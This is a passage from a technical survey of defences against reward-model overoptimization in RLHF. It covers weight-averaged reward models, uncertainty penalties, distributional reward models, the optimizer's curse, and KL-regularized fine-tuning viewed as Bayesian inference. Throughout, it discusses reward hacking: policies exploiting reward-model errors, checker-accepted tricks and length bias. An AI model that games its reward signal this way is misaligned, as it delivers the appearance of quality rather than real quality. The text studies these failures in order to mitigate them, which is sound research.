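Scoring a response with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of scoring it with one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models) by averaging the reward models' weights to make a single network.

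Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that performs badly, because the two may encode the same function with differently arranged weights. It works here because all the reward models start from one pre-trained language model and stay close to it during fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues checked that a network with weights partway between those of two reward models is at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. To make the models differ, they varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started some from earlier checkpoints of the fine-tuned language model.

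Averaging weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging scores, but it suppresses quirks of individual runs more strongly. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a share p of the runs learn to use a feature, averaging scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p. Averaging weights scales the feature by p in each layer, so its influence is proportional to p². A quirk that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence under both.

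An experiment with 25% of the training labels flipped fits this account. A model made by averaging the weights of two reward models reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than an average of their scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against the averaged weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also produced the training labels, so the result shows that weight averaging captured that labeler's preferences better, but not that people preferred the summaries. Quality, as measured by a separate, larger reward model, still declined eventually. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the decline without raising the peak. Ramé and colleagues limited their score-averaging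 comparison to two models because of the cost, and they didn't test their method against an uncertainty penalty.

Weight averaging also discards the disagreement between the reward models, because it produces a single network that again gives only a point estimate of each response's reward. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this loss but note that simple averages often did as well as uncertainty penalties in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. They also say that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

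*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety inside one network. Fu and Xue copy some of the network's layers into eight "experts", one always active and seven used selectively. They train the experts on preference labels, then merge them into an ordinary reward model. In PPO runs with a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, their best versions generally reached higher gold scores than WARM with three models or an ensemble of four under any of the three rules. The gold score still declined after its peak. On held-out helpfulness labels, the ensemble was 55.0% accurate with the mean, 54.8% with the minimum and 54.6% with the variance penalty, while Fu and Xue's best version reached 57.6%. All of these reward models are weak, so the comparison may not hold for the much more accurate ones that developers use.

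### Penalizing the standard deviation

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that the KL penalty is weakest against some of the responses that matter most. The penalty on a single response is β log(π/π_ref), so it grows slowly as the response becomes more common. With β at 0.1, a bad response with a probability of one in a million under the reference model and two in a million under the policy receives a penalty of 0.07. If its probability under the policy is below one in a million, the penalty becomes a bonus. If the reward model overrates the response by 3 points, training will make it more common, and at a probability of 1% the penalty is still only 0.92.

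Zhai and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and also subtract a multiple of the standard deviation across a LoRA ensemble. They found that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles were too similar to estimate uncertainty well, so they added a training term that favors linearly independent weight matrices across members. During reinforcement learning, they measure each response's uncertainty relative to the average for earlier responses, so responses with below-average uncertainty receive a small bonus.

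Zhai and colleagues report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization on a summarization task and an assistant task. The summarization labels came from the gold model rather than from human raters, much as in the study by Coste and colleagues. The assistant task used human labels, but its gold model had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model's 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues chose this gold model because it had been trained on more data.

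### Penalties from a predicted distribution

A single reward model can also output a reward distribution for each response, which removes the need for an ensemble. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a network, PURM, to output the distribution's mean and standard deviation. The probability that raters prefer one response to another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both responses' distributions. PURM's structure is close to the mean-and-variance model that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden context.

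PURM measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier responses, then subtracts λ times the average overlap from the reward. The idea behind using overlap instead of the standard deviation itself is that a standard deviation of 10 matters little if the means are thousands of points apart. For two distributions with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d, the overlap is e^(−d²/(8s²)). If s is 1, the overlap is 0.88 when d is 1 and 0.14 when d is 4. But the formula gives low uncertainty to any response whose mean is far above the rest, including one that the reward model scores far too high.

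Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested PURM by splitting their preference data in half. They used one half to train the reward models they were comparing, all based on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the other half to train a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. They then ran PPO on a 3-billion-parameter policy. Measured quality began to fall after about 1,500 steps with a standard reward model and slightly later with a five-member ensemble. With PURM, it reached a higher peak and began to fall at around 3,000 steps, so the penalty postponed overoptimization without preventing it. Because this separate model was trained on half of the same data, it could share systematic errors with the reward models being compared, which would inflate measured quality in all of these runs.

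*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) predicts several distributions for each response. Eight small heads on a frozen reward model each output a mean and a standard deviation, and a router weights the heads according to the prompt. After training, some heads were most accurate on humor and storytelling and others on rigor and factual accuracy.

PRISM sets the policy's reward to the probability that its response beats a fixed baseline response. A larger standard deviation moves this probability toward one half, so uncertainty makes rewards less extreme in both directions, whereas an uncertainty penalty only lowers them. Suppose, for a single head, that the response's mean is 2 points above the baseline's. The reward is 0.998 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but 0.76 if both are 2. For a response 2 points below the baseline, the same increase in uncertainty raises the reward from 0.002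 to 0.24.

Zhou and colleagues trained three policies against PRISM and against simpler versions of it. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model led to a sharp fall in win rate after an early peak, and PRISM didn't. The final policies scored as follows on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Reward | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
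| Standard Bradley-Terry | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| PRISM's means only | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| Full PRISM | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows, which is at most one point, to the information in the variances. However, the version that uses only means also replaces the probability of beating a baseline with an ordinary score. A probability can't exceed 1, which by itself limits what a policy gains from an overrated response. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

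Both methods predict more uncertainty on unfamiliar data. PURM's estimate was 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, and PRISM's was about 25% higher on a benchmark outside its training data. But both also learn a large standard deviation where labels conflict. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell again, as aleatoric uncertainty does. Penalizing this uncertainty steers the policy away from responses that divide raters, even where thousands of labels have established their average reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately reduces rewards for both the reward model's uncertainty and inconsistency in the preferences.

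### Errors that help training

An uncertainty penalty assumes that a wrong reward is harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on the policy and on how it learns. They analyze policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs. In their simplest case, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to

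(current probability) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response first and can then take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 too, only the best response grows, and the policy reaches it sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved has no upper limit as the starting probability of the best response shrinks.

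Other errors hardly matter. Training makes a response less likely if its reward is below the policy's average, so how far below seldom matters. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect at first. This gives only limited reassurance about overoptimization, because the proof requires the response's starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of training. An overrated response that is rare at the start can still come to dominate the policy's output in a long run. Errors do harm when they give a bad response a high reward, and they can also slow learning when they give a fairly common bad response a mediocre reward.

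Applying the same penalty to every response with an uncertain reward can therefore help or hurt. Lowering the reward of a common, mediocre response may speed up learning, but lowering that of an excellent, unfamiliar one hinders it. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues also found the stalling effect in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one.

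To test whether this theory improves the evaluation of reward models, they trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in quality with another reward model. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the gains poorly. A modified accuracy, which ignores a ranking mistake if the worse response scores below the policy's average, usually predicted them better, but its rank correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

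## Does Bayesian reasoning call for an uncertainty penalty?

Bayesian reasoning doesn't call for an uncertainty penalty if the aim is to maximize expected reward, because then only the average of a response's possible rewards matters. The penalties that delayed overoptimization in experiments therefore need another justification.

### Expected reward ignores the spread

Suppose a system has a posterior over the reward of each response, with mean μ(x, y). Averaged over that posterior, the RLHF objective becomes

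(average of μ(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The KL term doesn't contain the reward, so averaging over the posterior leaves it unchanged. Two posteriors with the same mean rewards lead to the same policy, even if one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first infer what the designer may want and then add caution in a separate step, through risk-averse planning. Suppose that lava is worth 5 under half of the plausible reward functions and −5 under the other half, while dirt is worth 0 under all of them. Lava and dirt both have an expected reward of 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward has no reason to go around the lava. It avoids lava only if it gives bad outcomes extra weight or starts with a prior under which lava is bad on average.

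When a system can still learn, uncertainty can even count in a response's favor, because trying the response provides information. "Curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty for best-of-n sampling, where the reward model no longer learns from new responses. But for a system that maximizes expected reward, the end of learning only removes the reason for a bonus, so the right adjustment is zero.

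### One formula with two signs

When the reward r is known, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). For the case where r is uncertain, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, derives two single-number replacements for r, one that raises uncertain rewards and one that lowers them.

The optimistic version comes from control as inference. This method treats "the response is optimal" as an event with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest is 0, and infers which responses make the event likely. Averaging that probability over the posterior gives an effective reward of

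β log E[e^(r/β)]

This is never below the mean, because the exponential gives a possible gain more weight than an equal possible loss. Hahami and colleagues call it the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward under that likelihood. The optimism comes from the likelihood, not from Bayes' rule. With β at 1, the likelihood gives a reward of 2 about 55 times the weight of a reward of −2. A system that weights every point of reward equally would use the mean.

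The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who can replace the posterior p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest possible sum of the expected reward under Q and this cost. The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which gives

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

This is never above the mean. The formula can also be interpreted without an adversary. Suppose someone's satisfaction with a reward r is −e^(−r/β), so each extra point adds less than the one before. The formula then gives the certain reward that they would find just as good as the uncertain one. It can therefore represent either distrust of the posterior or ordinary risk aversion.

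### Eight high scores and two low ones

Suppose β is 1, eight of ten reward models score a response at 2, and the other two score it at −2. All ten score a rival response at 1.0, so its value is 1.0 under every rule. The table shows the disputed response's value under each rule and how often a policy would choose it over the rival if the reference model gave both the same probability.

| Rule | Value of the disputed response | Chosen over the rival |
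|---|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | 1.78 | 69% |
| Mean | 1.2 | 55% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 25% |
| Pessimistic formula | −0.46 | 19% |
| Minimum | −2 | 5% |

Which response wins depends on the rule. In the pessimistic calculation, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the expected reward to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives a total of −0.46.

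The same ten scores are consistent with two explanations. If the ten models are a fair sample of the posterior, choosing the rival gives up 0.2 points on average in exchange for certainty. If the two low scores instead reflect a flaw that the other eight models missed, the disputed response is worth −2 and the mean is far too high.

### Where the variance coefficient comes from

The adversary's cost coefficient β connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested. A very large β makes every distortion too expensive, which leaves the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

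μ − σ²/(2β) + further terms

where σ² is the variance. For a normal distribution the further terms are zero, so the variance penalty is exact with λ = 1/(2β). In the example the variance is 2.56 and λ is 0.5, so the result is 1.2 − 1.28 = −0.08.

The scores in the example are far from normal, and the approximation breaks down as β falls:

| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
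| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

When β is below 0.4, the variance rule gives a value below −2, which is the lowest score any of the ten models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, partly because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But a variance estimate from five members typically has a relative error of about 71%. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by nine instead of ten, as Hahami and colleagues do, also changes the result in the example from −0.08 to −0.22.

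RLHF pipelines often use a β well below 1. In some of their runs, Coste and colleagues combined a KL weight of 0.01 with a λ of 0.1, whereas setting λ to 1/(2β) would make it 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. But the derivation doesn't require the adversary's coefficient, which penalizes distorting the posterior, to equal the policy's, which penalizes moving away from the reference model. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. Choosing the strength of the penalty therefore requires a judgment about how far to distrust the posterior.

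### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysis gives a different reason to lower high scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example from that paper in which every option is worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. Best-of-n sampling also picks the option with the highest score, so it favors responses whose scores happen to be too high.

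In a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision wrong. If all the errors are equally large, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Suppose rewards have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score has a normal error with variance v. The posterior mean is then the score divided by 1 + v. A familiar response with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.6. An unfamiliar response with a score of 3 and an error variance of 2 has a posterior mean of 1.0, so the familiar response ranks higher.

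This shrinkage resembles an uncertainty penalty because it lowers the familiar response's score by 0.4 and the unfamiliar one's by 2. But shrinkage raises low scores, moving an unfamiliar response from −3 to −1, whereas a penalty would lower that score further.

A correct posterior mean removes the curse however many responses the system searches. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The posterior mean of a response is the average of its true reward given all the scores. The system chooses using those same scores, so the choice adds no information and the average stays the same. Suppose there are 16 responses, and rewards and errors both have variance 1. The highest score averages 2.50, but the true reward of that response averages only 1.25. The posterior mean is half the score, so it also averages 1.25.

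Maximum-likelihood scores are not shrunk to account for limited data. Three labels out of four and 75 out of 100 both give a reward gap of 1.10, although the smaller sample calls for more shrinkage. Averaging an ensemble doesn't solve this, because its members are fitted to much the same labels and share much of the same sampling error. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the case for pessimism with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain score. Shrinkage may well reverse their order if the scores are maximum-likelihood estimates. Posterior means already include the shrinkage, so adding a penalty would count the same uncertainty twice.

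The remedy depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions are supposed to come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. In the example with 16 responses, a system that wrongly assumed a prior variance of 4 would multiply scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and overestimate its choice by 0.75. With 10,000 responses, the overestimate would be about 1.6, so a mistake in the prior causes a larger error the harder the system optimizes.

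Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also compared rewrites from runs with 256 questions by their scores on a fixed subset of 16. On that subset, the winning rewrites' lead over the average rewrite in their round was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the held-out value. Yet a Bayesian rule for accepting rewrites led to no better instructions than keeping the highest-scoring rewrite, which fits Gelman's distinction between estimates and decisions. The loops also reused the same questions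 in every round, which violates the rule's assumptions.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a penalty can protect a policy from errors in maximum-likelihood scores. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, fits the weights as usual and then constructs a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability. It values each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the region would give it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. For each policy, this works out as

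(estimated average reward) − f × u

where f is the size of the region and u has the same form as the spread from the Bayesian linear head, calculated for the policy's average features. The penalty is thus proportional to a standard deviation instead of a variance.

With n labels and d features, the policy chosen by the pessimistic method falls short of the best one by at most roughly √(d/n), provided that the labels cover the kinds of responses the best policy gives. They needn't cover the bad responses. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which the policy chosen by maximum likelihood falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. The pessimistic method's shortfall there shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

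These results compare pessimism with maximum likelihood, not with the posterior mean. In the earlier example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and one unlucky label favors the third over the first. Suppose the other 1,000 labels establish that the first response is better than the second by 1, and each reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior mean then puts the third response 0.19 above the first, whereas maximum likelihood puts it infinitely far above. A system that chooses by posterior mean therefore still chooses the wrong response.

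The standard deviation of that gap is about 1.1, so a penalty of one-fifth of a standard deviation would prevent the mistake. But averaged over all the rewards the prior allows, no rule does better than the posterior mean. The penalty leads to a worse choice when the third response really is better.

### When the posterior is wrong

The posterior mean is best on average only if the prior and the likelihood are right. If no reward function in the model matches how raters choose, the posterior typically concentrates on the closest one as labels accumulate. The decision-theory paper *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) takes this result from Berk (1966). The paper uses one parameter for the decision maker's fear that the model is misspecified, and keeps it separate from the posterior and from the decision maker's attitude to the uncertainty in the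 posterior.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) suggests studying how expected loss varies over all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the posterior. The adversary in the pessimistic formula follows the same idea. However, *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that a large dataset can make the posterior extremely concentrated. The set of nearby distributions is then very small, so a decision can look robust even though the model is badly wrong.

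The pessimistic formula has this weakness too. If all ten reward models score a response at 3, the formula gives 3 for every β, because the adversary can only reweight rewards that have some probability under the posterior. For a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty at a β of 1 is 0.005.

### What a penalty stands in for

An uncertainty penalty applied to maximum-likelihood scores mostly stands in for a missing prior. An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests how much that prior can matter. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to math problems, then used its prediction error on new responses as the penalty. They tested this on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by choosing among 512 responses to each question. Choosing by the reward model's score alone gave 1.7% accuracy, subtracting the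 penalty from the score gave 11.0%, and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the score, gave 22.1%. In this test, how typical a response was gave better evidence of a correct answer than the score did, so the penalty did more than express doubt about the score.

A penalty can also compensate for how poorly preference labels measure stakes. In principle, a Bayesian accounts for a possible disaster by assigning it a very low reward, so a 2% chance of −100 lowers the expected reward by 2 points. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters reject the worse response 99.75% of the time when the two rewards differ by 6, and almost always when they differ by 60. Labels therefore contain little information about whether a response is merely bad or disastrous, which is a reason to give low rewards extra weight.

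Distrust of the model calls for a penalty that grows with distance from the labeled responses, even when all the reward models agree. More labels of the same kind should reduce the shrinkage from a prior but shouldn't eliminate this penalty. The usual variance penalty has a single coefficient for all of these purposes.

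## Is KL-regularized fine-tuning Bayesian inference, and does it protect against reward errors?

An uncertainty penalty changes the reward that a pipeline optimizes. The KL penalty leaves that reward unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, regardless of how uncertain the reward is. Fine-tuning under the KL penalty is mathematically a Bayesian update, but it updates a distribution over responses, not beliefs about what people want. The KL penalty therefore protects against reward errors only to the extent that those errors grow with distance from the reference model.

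### The best policy as a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy trained only to maximize average reward, with no KL penalty, ends up giving the single highest-scoring response every time. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward function, because putting any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the average.

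With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = average over π of [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × average over π of log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The values of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) sum to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

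The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence from π*. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. This policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior, π_ref, multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence and then rescaled.

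Suppose the reference model assigns three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the factors exp(reward/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 1.98, gives new probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the third response gets 96% of the probability.

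The table compares three policies at β = 1. The last two columns always add up to log Z, or 0.68, apart from rounding.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from the reference model | Objective | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Always the third response | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.99 |
| π* | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0 |

A language model can't represent every distribution over texts, so training approximates the target with the closest distribution the model can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference. Filtering can sample from the same target without any training. At β = 1, a developer could draw responses from the reference model and keep the three kinds with probabilities of 14%, 37% and 100%. The developer would keep about 27% of the draws, and these would follow π* exactly. Korbak and colleagues value separating the target from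 the method of reaching it, because a developer can then ask whether a bad result comes from the wrong target or a poor approximation.

### What is being inferred

In the earlier example, the unknown was whether the user wanted accuracy or a confident tone, and the evidence was a set of labels. KL-regularized fine-tuning applies the same rule to different quantities.

| | Inference about preferences | KL-regularized fine-tuning |
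|---|---|---|
| Unknown | What the user wants | Which response to give |
| Prior | Belief before any labels | How often the reference model gives each response |
| Evidence | Preference labels | An assumed event, "the response is optimal" |
| Ten times as many labels with the same split | A narrower posterior | No change if the scores stay the same |

The event is the same as in control as inference, and its probability is e^r when β = 1. Korbak and colleagues assume that it happened, although nobody observes it.

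The reward function ranks the third response first with no uncertainty, so that response's probability of 0.37 is not a 37% chance that it is the best one. The first response's prior of 0.7 reflects the texts that the reference model learned from, not a belief that the response is good, so a common mistake can have a higher prior than a rare correct answer.

The developer also chooses how strong the evidence is by setting β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect as conditioning on the event four times, because e^(r/0.25) is the fourth power of e^r. In ordinary inference, that would take four independent observations.

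The number of labels has no such effect. When 3 of 4 labels favor a response, the reward gap is the same as when 75 of 100 do, so the policy is also the same unless the pipeline replaces each score with an average over the possible rewards.

### When the update is exact

In one case, people can observe the event. Suppose raters mark individual responses as good or bad, r is the log probability of a "good" mark, and β is 1. Then e^(r/β) is the probability of a "good" mark, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that a rater approved them. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a text that a rater might find offensive.

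If raters approve the three responses 10%, 30% and 80% of the time, then of 1,000 draws from the reference model they approve 70 of the first kind, 60 of the second and 80 of the third. Fine-tuning gives the third response its conditional probability given approval, which is 80/210, or 38%.

KL-regularized fine-tuning conditions on the rating. Suppose 40% of the reference model's answers are correct but hedged and 60% are wrong but confident, and raters approve 60% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Conditioning on approval lowers the share of correct answers from 40% to 36%. At β = 0.25 the share falls to 26%, because fine-tuning then counts the same misleading approval as four independent pieces of evidence.

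Bradley-Terry scores generally don't satisfy the condition for an exact update, because they come from the odds of winning a comparison. Suppose a rater compares two responses by judging each one separately, repeating the judgments until exactly one response passes. If the approval rates are 80% and 10%, the odds in favor of the first response are (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2), or 36 to 1, but its approval rate is only 8 times as high. Fine-tuning on the comparison scores at β = 1 would therefore favor the first response more strongly than conditioning on approval does.

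Exact conditioning also preserves the reference model's mix of approved responses. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies what happens when an automatic checker accepts some tricks along with correct answers. Since both earn the same reward, the KL penalty pulls their ratio back toward the reference model's. In one setting, training had made the tricks rarer than in the reference model, and raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another run, with plain gradient descent, the share of tricks rose from 5% to 100% and accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero, so the reference model's mix would have been far better. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce, which cannot be determined from β.

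### Is it still reward maximization?

One can also describe KL-regularized fine-tuning as ordinary reward maximization with a modified reward, r(y) + β log (π_ref(y) / π(y)). Korbak and colleagues accept this description as correct but find it uninformative. The modified reward depends on the policy being trained, and the Bayesian derivation justifies this choice of reward while reinforcement learning does not.

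Korbak and colleagues also argue from empirical results that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes divergence from a target distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone has produced repetitive, less fluent text in tasks from translation to code generation. Some methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution work well even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. One of these, generative distributional control, minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results.

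The Bayesian view explains well why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied, but fluent text can still receive a reward it doesn't deserve. Training without a KL penalty ends in distribution collapse if it runs long enough, but a run that stops earlier may not collapse. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement-learning experiments, and the gold score still rose before it fell.

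Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. They take the reward model as given, although a policy can exploit its errors and the selection of raters shapes what the reward model learns. Their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why average reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training in earlier RLHF experiments.

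The exact posterior, π*, has this property in a simple case. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, π* raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. But a policy partway through training needn't equal π* for any β, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

Gao and colleagues tentatively used the Bayesian view to explain one of their results. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though one might expect the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They suggest that a larger model may simply be a more accurate prior, but they tested only two sizes.

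### A penalty that works like early stopping

The penalty can't help when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, because the learned reward alone then determines their ratio under π*. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, makes this point and calls it the source of reward hacking. If the reward model scores the worse of two such outputs 2 points higher, π* produces it 7.4 times as often as the better one at β = 1, and almost 3,000 times as often at β = 0.25.

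Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning the gold score follows d(a − b log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. They tested several strengths of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. The ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues fit this pattern, since a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization of a single reward model also lowered the final gold score.

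At the same distance from the reference model, penalized policies had higher learned scores than unpenalized ones but no measurably higher gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. This is probably because the penalty pushes the policy to get as much reward as possible from each unit of divergence, and errors in the reward model can raise the learned score just as real quality does.

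Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also has a built-in constraint that keeps each policy close to a recent version of itself. They don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

They also doubt that KL divergence measures the amount of optimization well. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses moves the policy only about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for a similar effect. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to quality, which increases the divergence harmlessly, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal and add little divergence.

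Later experiments support the main point. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge model with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a much larger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. A policy kept close to the reference model may therefore be able to exploit only the crudest errors, such as a bias toward length, which raters and reward models often share.

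*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a case where the Bayesian formula predicts the learned reward but not the true one. Some pipelines periodically reset the reference model to the current policy and continue training. After k rounds at strength β, the best policy is the original reference model times e^(kr/β), the same as after a single round at strength β/k. From a Bayesian view, this wrongly counts the same evidence k times, because each round takes the last posterior as its prior and updates again on the same reward. In the experiments, resets gave roughly the same learned reward as a single round with a weaker penalty, but a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, which the formula omits because it describes only the endpoint.

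### Rare responses with enormous errors

A small KL divergence doesn't always limit how much reward a policy can gain from errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true value plus an error and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

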